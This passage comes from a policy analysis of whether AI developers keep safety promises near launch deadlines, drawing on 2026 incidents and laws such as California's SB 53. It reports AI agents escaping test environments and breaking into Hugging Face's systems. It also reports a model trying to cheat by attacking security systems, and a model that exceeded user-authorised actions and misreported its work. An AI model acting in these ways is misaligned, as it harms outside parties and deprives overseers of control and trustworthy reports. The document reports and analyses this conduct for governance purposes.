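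They are less worried than other critics partly because they already doubted Anthropic would pause. This may underrate the old promise. In the reputation models, a small chance that the threat is real can keep challengers away. Similarly, a promise that was only 10% likely to hold might have persuaded product teams to start work on safeguards earlier.

GovAI would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. These would be easy to keep because neither depends on solving a research problem before a launch. GovAI also notes that Anthropic hasn't made clear whether it would pause if it failed to meet even its reduced commitments. Anthropic could have retained a promise to pause for the safeguards it already knew how to provide, but GovAI doesn't include this among its three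 options.

### Other developers' promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached certain danger levels. Some made their pledges depend on competitors. The institute's two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), adds that they did this "despite calling publicly for a pause" and quotes reviewers who accused them of "moving goalposts".

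Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. The institute behind the grades has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so they are not neutral on how much changes to the pledges matter. Readers can more easily check whether a company has changed a pledge's wording.

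The finding can be consistent with Zhu's count of revisions, in which Meta and, on one occasion, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened, because a company can improve many parts of a framework while weakening the part that might stop a launch. The last-round model predicts this combination, but a race between companies would also produce it, since a pause is what would help competitors most. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

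### Testing the explanations

The cases are a poor sample of how developers treat their promises, because most are here only because journalists or critics noticed them, and kept promises get little coverage. Developers also launch models so often that some policy revisions will fall just before a launch by chance. Suppose a company launches an important model every two months and revises its policy at random times. About 13% of its revisions would fall in the eight days before a launch. Anthropic made five revisions between October 2024 and April 2026. Under these assumptions, the chance that at least one of the five would fall in that window is about one in two, and the chance that three or more would is about one in fifty. Three did, in October 2024 (a week before Anthropic launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet), May 2025 and April 2026. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, although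 choosing the eight-day window after seeing the dates makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The timing may also be innocent, since a company may want its rules up to date before it applies them to a new model.

| Case | Nearby launch | Did the developer cite rivals? | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's missing model card | Still missing about two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | It had tested the model and a report was coming |
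| OpenAI's shorter tests | Reported within days of o3 | No | More efficient testing |
| OpenAI's new framework | One day before o3 | Yes | Some risks are better handled after release, and rivals may change the danger |
| Anthropic's tests for the next level | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | No | Thresholds don't come in neat levels |
| Anthropic's security standard | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | No | Insider theft adds little risk |
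| Anthropic's version 3.0 | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6, 42 days before Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, and requirements too hard to meet alone |

Google's late model card fits the last-round model well. The rule was sound and writing the card required no scientific breakthrough, but Google launched the AI model before the card was ready. An outside observer could not distinguish this from a promise that never bound anyone, since in both cases the company loses too little by breaking its word. Competition may have increased what Google stood to lose by waiting, but even a modest loss would have been enough reason to launch.

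OpenAI's rival clause is the best evidence for a race, because it applies only if a competitor acts first. The shorter tests could also be the result of a race, if the people who spoke to the Financial Times were right about the pressure. Neither is much evidence for an empty veto, because no safety officer is known to have objected and then given way.

Anthropic's change to its security standard is harder to classify. It came just before the first launch the standard would apply to, and it removed a requirement that Karnofsky thinks was, if read strictly, unrealistic in the time available. Either an empty threat or a badly designed rule would explain this. The race explains the change less well, since Anthropic kept expensive jailbreak protections that could have annoyed customers and removed a requirement that customers would never have noticed. The earlier decision about tests for the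 next level looks more like a change of design, because it came well before the launch and Anthropic gave a reason that has little to do with speed.

Version 3.0 offers some support for each explanation. Anthropic cites its competitors, as a developer in a race would. It had already gained recruits and goodwill from the old promise, which fits the theory of time inconsistency. Some of the requirements were impossible to meet on any likely schedule, which is a design flaw. The policy had also always contained an exception, which could mean that the promise was never binding, but the year Karnofsky spent pushing to replace it suggests that it did bind the company to some extent.

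Two details favour the last-round model. First, Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, writes that he doesn't believe any leading AI company would unilaterally pause, or slow down by much, because of a policy like this. He is saying directly that the threat was empty. Second, Anthropic replaced a promise that could stop a model with several that could not. Risk Reports, for example, take a lot of work, but the company publishes them on a separate schedule instead of with each new model, so an unfinished report need not hold up a launch. Karnofsky would answer that he chose the new promises because the company can achieve them, which is also true.

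Competition may be a smaller reason for version 3.0 than Anthropic suggests, because the pause might have been long. In the launch example, the veto-holder would lose only 5 if every developer delayed by a month, little enough for her to keep her promise. But Karnofsky thought that meeting the old requirements could mean pausing for years. At 5 a month, she would lose 60 in a year even without competition, far more than she would lose from the added harm and a heavy penalty for breaking her word combined. On these invented numbers, an agreement among all the developers would be enough for her to keep a promise to wait a month, but not a year.

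## Launches delayed or cancelled on safety grounds

Developers have also held models back. Anthropic withheld one from general release in April 2026. OpenAI slowed work on another in August and cancelled a third in September, shortly before its planned launch. These cases show that deadlines do not always make companies give way. But under the veto condition, a veto-holder refuses whenever it would lose less by waiting than by launching, so the cases count against the backward-induction model only if the companies gave up more by holding back than they stood to lose by launching.

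### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all with the usual safeguards deliberately lowered. OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

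According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) on the latest models it meant to release.

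The launch example leaves out harm done during testing. A veto over a launch could not stop the damage the agents did then, so OpenAI had to interrupt the research itself.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release next, had no part in the breach. But on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

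OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The article suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI had only preliminary results, so it could easily have decided that Astra was below the threshold, but it chose the finding that slowed OpenAI down. It acted alone, and its notices about Astra don't mention the framework's clause about rivals.

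The decision counts somewhat against Holden Karnofsky's view that no leading company would pause, or slow down by much, because of a policy like this. Axios reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards. Whether it slowed down "by much" is debatable. On 18 August the company still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date given in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first notice. OpenAI had not announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

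### Were the safeguards ready?

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met its framework's standard for release. In the company's tests of jailbreaks aimed at hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests, based on the Hugging Face breach, that gave a model a very hard task and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra did not try it in any.

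These are large improvements on the previous model, but the framework doesn't define a sufficient refusal rate. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so other layers of protection would have to catch it. Two days before the release, OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on its safeguards to find weaknesses.

OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, and it warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending against hackers. This resembles the bargain in the launch example where the veto-holder accepts partial safeguards, except that OpenAI also limited access to the dangerous abilities. The restricted launch let the company start selling the model before it was sure that everyone could use all of it safely.

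OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. On 18 August it said it needed a broader approach than the existing document, and two weeks later it approved Astra under that document. The changes it described would make the rules stricter, with more monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, so they don't look like an attempt to get Astra released. But if the tests had gone badly, the executives who had to decide on the launch could also have proposed an easier standard, which makes Astra's passing less impressive.

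### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

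In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. One tested whether the model stayed within the actions that users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also make the agent more inclined to get around a restriction than to stop and ask.

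OpenAI's researchers raised the security concerns that delayed its latest model, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). This is the closest known case to the one in the backward-induction model, because staff found a problem a few weeks before launch and the company decided not to go ahead. No dispute has been reported, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone in OpenAI's leadership wanted to launch. If the product leaders agreed that the AI model was bad, nobody had to use a veto.

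Jain succeeded Johannes Heidecke, who had left by August. She may have had a reason to stand firm early, because in the reputation models a refusal is worth most to someone with a veto who still has many launches ahead.

The cancellation delayed customers' access to an improved Astra by only about a month. They had been due one in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

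### Anthropic's restricted release and its refusal to pause

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, and gave access only to selected partners. Axios describes Mythos as Anthropic's most capable model for cyber work. Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

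No specific promise seems to have forced this decision, since hacking is not one of the capabilities listed in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The breach cost in the veto condition was therefore close to zero. Anthropic held the model back anyway, presumably because it thought a general release would do enough harm, to others or to its own reputation, to outweigh the lost sales. The decision is encouraging evidence about Anthropic's motives, but it is little evidence of whether promises bind the company, because Anthropic seems to have had enough reason to hold the model back without one.

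In August, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to swap their usual roles. On the 14th, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that its largest training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but only after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection.

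Recent events explain this difference better than a simple race between developers does, since each company had the other close behind it. OpenAI had a public break-in to answer for and a model that might be Critical. Anthropic may have had less reason to stop, but it judged the risk itself and stood to lose by pausing.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100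 technical employees from work on making models more capable to safety projects.

A delay at this stage has an advantage over a veto in the last week because nobody has promised the model to customers yet, and six weeks of security work makes the safeguards less likely to be late when the launch approaches. OpenAI has also moved a check earlier. It describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model like Astra before the company's own staff start using it.

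### The two sides of the inequality

Nobody outside the companies can quantify the expected harm, the breach cost or the delay cost in 2026, but it is fairly clear which way most of them moved.

The breach at Hugging Face raised the expected harm. In the launch example, if a recent accident persuades the veto-holder that the chance of another is 4% instead of 2%, her expected loss from launching rises from 10 to 16. That is more than the 15 she would lose by waiting, so she refuses, even if the promise and the penalty for breaking it stay the same. A similar revision could explain much of what OpenAI did in August. If so, the company's caution might fade after a year without another accident.

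Staff departures probably gave OpenAI more to lose by breaking its safety commitments. Besides Heidecke, it had recently lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar; its former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios does not report why they left, so some may have had reasons unrelated to safety. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Such people are hard to replace, and those who remain can see whether the company keeps its commitments.

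OpenAI also faced political pressure. After the breach, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to Rep. Lieu's office. The government was also setting up a process for reviewing new models. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The company's own tests had found the model more deceptive than the last one, so launching it that week would have been politically risky.

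Both companies were expected to sell shares to the public, which could have affected either side of the inequality. An accident shortly before the sale could scare investors away, but so could news that a competitor had pulled ahead. It is hard to say which would worry an executive more.

The delay cost was probably low for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days before the news of the cancellation, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Much of the revenue from GPT-6.1 would have come from customers already paying for one of these models. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If that shortage continued into October, a better model would have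 attracted customers OpenAI couldn't serve.

Delaying GPT-6 Astra itself probably cost OpenAI more. According to Seetharaman, OpenAI officials described the model as significantly more capable than anything the company then sold. The company's president called it a "generational leap".

### Costly refusals or cheap ones?

| Decision | Did a published commitment require it? | What the company could still sell | How long it lasted |
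|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Apparently not | Its earlier models, and Mythos to selected partners | About two months, until a safer version |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 days from the first notice to release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Not clearly | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | Cancelled, with a successor in November |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Apparently not | All its current models | At least six weeks |

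The companies say these decisions held them back. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after further security incidents, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

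This is probably partly true, but a company that wants credit for caution has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much it lost by being cautious. PitchBook's estimate of how quickly a benchmark lead fades gives a rough check. Starting six weeks late would use up about 8% to 15% of Anthropic's lead if it delayed the launch by as much. That loss is real but hardly ruinous, and Anthropic could recover part of it if its competitors slowed down too.

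None of these delays resembles the pause Karnofsky feared, which might have lasted years while competitors carried on. OpenAI's work in August was mostly engineering, such as isolating its test environments from the internet. The company could expect to finish it in weeks, a short enough delay for a veto to be credible. The cases are good evidence against the crude prediction that companies always give way, but they don't contradict the veto condition. To contradict it, a company would have to hold back its most valuable model for many months, with a competitor about to overtake it and no recent accident to frighten it.

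The type of danger also made refusing easier. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and the customers who run it would be among the first to suffer. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI was immediately accountable. In both cases, the developer would bear a large share of the harm. If a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, nearly all the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company, so a veto-holder who counts only the company's losses has much less reason to refuse.

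## Which commitments can hold at the deadline

A veto-holder keeps a safety promise when the added harm to her (H) plus her loss from breaking the promise (B) is at least as large as her loss from delay (D), or H + B ≥ D. In August 2026 OpenAI had just had an accident, which made the harm easy to imagine, but a company can't rely on a recent accident to make it cautious before every launch. It can choose promises that would hardly delay a launch, and lawmakers can raise the penalty for a breach or make breaches easier to detect.

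### Five kinds of promise, ranked

The table starts with the kind of promise a company is most likely to keep at the deadline.

| Promise | Delay cost | Breach cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards the company has already built | None, though they may be expensive to run | High if outsiders notice | Easy for jailbreak protections, hard for security |
| Publish a report by launch | Usually days | Bad press, and a possible fine in California | Very easy |
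| Allow outside tests of a fixed length | Known in advance, and none if the tests start early enough | Depends on whether the testers can speak publicly | Easy |
| Act only if rivals do | Lower than when acting alone | Low, since the company can blame a rival | Hard, because it takes facts about several companies |
| Withhold a model until a new safeguard works | Unknown, and possibly years of delay | Low compared with the delay | Hard, unless the company has defined "works" in advance |

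The order is a judgement about how likely a company is to keep each promise, not how much danger the promise prevents. The last promise would probably do the most good if a company kept it.

A finished safeguard can't delay a launch, so developers are tempted to drop it because of the resources it takes to run, such as the extra computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring needs. Outside researchers would soon notice if a company switched off its protections against jailbreaks, but they can't see how many employees have access to a model's weights.

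In the launch example, waiting a week for a report lowers the veto-holder's payoff by 3.5, so she will wait if breaking the commitment would lower it by 4. Anyone can check on launch day whether the report is on the company's website.

Two weeks of outside tests would cost her 7 if they began on the planned launch date, but nothing if they began two weeks earlier. The company promises only to allow the tests, so a bad result doesn't oblige it to delay the launch. But testers who are free to publish their findings can raise the breach cost of its other promises. The main danger is that the company allows the testers too little time, leaving them as rushed as the FDA's reviewers.

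A promise to wait for an unfinished safeguard is much harder to keep. If the safeguard needs six more months, the veto-holder loses 90 from the delay. With an expected harm of 6, the breach cost would have to be at least 84, or 21 times the original 4. A company can make this promise easier to check by naming the test that the safeguard must pass and letting someone else run it, but this doesn't shorten the delay.

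### What California's law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The clauses below come from AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025).

| Clause | Effect on the veto condition |
|---|---|
| A developer must comply with its own framework, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation | Raises the breach cost |
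| It must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or at launch | Makes a late report a breach |
| It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance | Raises the cost of hiding a breach |
| It must not punish safety staff who report violations to the authorities | Raises the chance of detection |
| It must publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days | Slightly raises the cost of amending a promise to avoid breaking it |

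Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, and it could describe the missing card as late because it had never promised a date. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law as soon as it launches a new model without the required summaries.

The protection for employees may matter more than the fine. In the launch example with a breach cost of 12, the veto is credible only if outsiders have at least a 75% chance of discovering a breach. Safety staff are well placed to know about a breach, and SB 53 protects them if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate, but not if they tell a journalist. This protection covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents, though others may have rights under California's general whistleblower law.

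SB 53 does less to restrain a company that rewrites its promises. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define a "material modification", so a company might argue that a change was too small to need a justification. The law also allows 30 days to publish the justification, so a company that weakened its framework eight days before a launch, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, could publish its reasons 22 days after the release.

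### The first accusations and the first lawsuit

Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for these fines, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has repeatedly made accusations. In February, Nolan (2026) reported the first accusation, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law.

A second set of accusations concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53. It sorts risks into four categories: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Each category except manipulation has three tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI did not publish a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6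 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The company had assessed the models under its separate *Preparedness Framework*, but according to the Midas Project that document does not cover loss of control.

OpenAI again said it had complied. The wording of its framework may help its case, because in it OpenAI says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Still, the accusation is possible only because OpenAI wrote down something specific enough for an outsider to look for.

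The state's first lawsuit came on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He had served a subpoena on the company at the end of September. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. It also reports OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

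OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of incidents (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on any of these claims.

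SB 53 fit the break-in poorly. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

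In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as a law OpenAI had opposed, but OpenAI's policy chief lists it among the laws the company has supported.

If Bonta wins, breaking a public safety promise could have consequences well beyond SB 53's fines. He has asked for a court order as well as penalties, and an order could stop OpenAI from running certain tests. But a suit for misleading the public also gives companies a reason to say less about their safeguards, because they could be accused of breaking any promise they make.

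### New York and the European Union

The amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement, developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum suits developers that launch one model after another, because breaking a commitment once raises the possible fine for the next violation. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has not yet enforced it.

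The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Developers that sign the safety chapter must assess a model's risks and go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. They also report to the EU's AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires public reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Reports to a regulator can include details that a company wouldn't publish, but employees and journalists can't help the regulator spot false claims in reports they haven't seen.

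When a developer rewrites its framework, the Code requires it to explain how and why in a changelog and to send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. OpenAI's framework adds that the company will write a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code that its yearly review finds.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, so it is closer to holding a veto than California's Attorney General is, at least over sales in Europe. It has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, and it does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

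### Review by the US government

A June 2026 executive order set out a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice the government has been more forceful. It used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as, in effect, a licensing system.

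A review like this could lower the delay cost of a company's own promises. Suppose a safeguard needs another month and the model must spend that month with government testers anyway. The company loses nothing more by finishing the safeguard, so even the veto-holder with a breach cost of 4 would insist on it. This works only if the company can keep working on its safeguards during the review and the review takes a predictable length of time, because product leaders will plan for three days if officials sometimes finish that quickly.

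The government also has its own reasons for stopping a model, which may have little to do with the company's promises. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the testing arrangement works. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the tests require or whether a model passed them.

### Auditors and independent directors

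Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies had started adopting the accord by early October, while state and federal investigators looked into their security, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

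This is a good promise by the ranking's standards because it has a date, it doesn't delay any launch, and whether each company has an auditor in January is a yes-or-no question. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have little to audit against for the first month.

An auditor changes the veto condition by making a breach more likely to become known. The size of this effect depends on who pays the auditor and who sees the results. A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and a report that only the company reads does almost nothing to deter a breach. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires third-party safety auditors. OpenAI endorsed a California bill that would set rules for the independence of AI auditors (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

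A board can stop a launch, while an auditor or a watchdog cannot. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's February 2025 update on its commitments. Giving the veto to people who lose little by waiting reduces the decision-maker's loss from delay, as in the theory of delegation.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that when OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit parent kept total control only in the narrow area of safety, because state attorneys general secured commitments about it. Directors who answer to a nonprofit should care less than investors about a month's lost sales, though they may still care somewhat because the nonprofit's wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares.

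### When rivals wait too

In the launch example, the veto-holder loses 15 by waiting a month if her company waits alone, but only 5 if every developer waits. She loses 10 by giving way, so an agreement among developers can make her veto credible without any larger penalty.

She also has to believe that the others are waiting. Suppose competitors might secretly carry on, in which case she would lose as much ground as if she had waited alone. Her expected loss from waiting a month is 5 plus 10 times the chance that they do, so she will wait if that chance is at most 50%. If the agreement requires six weeks, she can tolerate only about a 17% chance. At two months, the postponed revenue alone reaches 10, so she will wait only if she is certain that nobody is cheating. Longer pauses therefore need much better checks that competitors are waiting too.

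In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and no company promised to. The petition leaves the veto condition unchanged for now, but the tools they requested would let each company check on the others.

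Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. They could, but in the example a company loses three times as much by stopping alone as by stopping with the others. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies did. His objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one, because a developer many months behind would gain little from a month's delay but might take the lead during a year's delay.

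The same article describes a suspicion that leading companies want rules to keep newcomers out. An agreement to delay could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned this difficulty when he signed the statement. This legal risk is one reason to involve the government, which could authorise an agreement as well as check it.

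*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, an announcement from Senator Wiener's office, proposes a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that companies would negotiate jointly and independent third parties would verify. The lawmakers, who were behind the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, wanted companies to start without waiting for governments. Verification does more than anything else in the proposal to make a promise to delay credible, because it lowers the chance of secret cheating. The announcement sets no length for a delay and no penalty for leaving.

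OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by ai-today.org, developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI also plans to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to help developers agree on how capable a model is. A common measure would make it harder for a company to avoid a safeguard by deciding that its model fell short of the threshold.

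OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass the check. Until developers specify both, and name someone who can require a pause, a company could endorse the proposal without changing anything it does.

### Small fines, easy promises and rigid rules

The obvious objection to these laws is that the fines are small relative to revenue. The smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation.

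The comparison is a little unfair, because a delayed launch loses a company only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 20%. The maximum Californian fine would equal about four days of that extra revenue for that smallest company, and about an hour and a half for a company with revenue of $30 billion a year. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would equal about 55 days of extra revenue, whatever the company's size. These figures leave out ground lost to competitors, so the delays a fine could outweigh are shorter. In principle, a European fine could support a promise to wait a few weeks. A single Californian fine could support little more than a promise to publish a report on time, unless the bad publicity and the lawsuit hurt the company more than the fine.

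Companies can also respond to a duty to keep their promises by making easier ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says SB 53 leaves it "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Some of the rules in OpenAI's framework are undemanding. The company "may" seek input from outside experts. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and it describes its tiers for loss of control the same way, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that launches models as often as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026 could use that exception often.

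The framework does make one demanding promise, that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. SB 53 makes this promise enforceable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. Lawmakers could deal with easy promises by setting a few minimum requirements themselves, such as a fixed period of outside testing. Every developer would then face the same delay, so waiting would put each one less far behind its competitors. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national requirements along these lines, including common testing and independent assessment.

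Some fixed requirements, however, will be wrong. Holden Karnofsky describes rules in Anthropic's old policy that diverted staff from more useful work, and laws are usually slower to change than company policies. SB 53 avoids locking in bad rules by letting companies revise their frameworks freely, but this also lets them loosen a promise in the last week before a launch.

A notice period might reduce both problems. A company could strengthen its framework at any time, but a weaker rule would apply only to models launched at least 60 days after the company published it. A company that had learned a rule was badly designed would still have reason to change it two months later. A company that only wanted to get a particular model out in June would have to publish the weaker rule by April, while critics still had time to object and engineers had time to finish the safeguard. However, a bad rule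 could delay a good model by up to two months. Companies and regulators would also argue over which changes count as weakening, since a single revision often makes some rules stricter and others looser.
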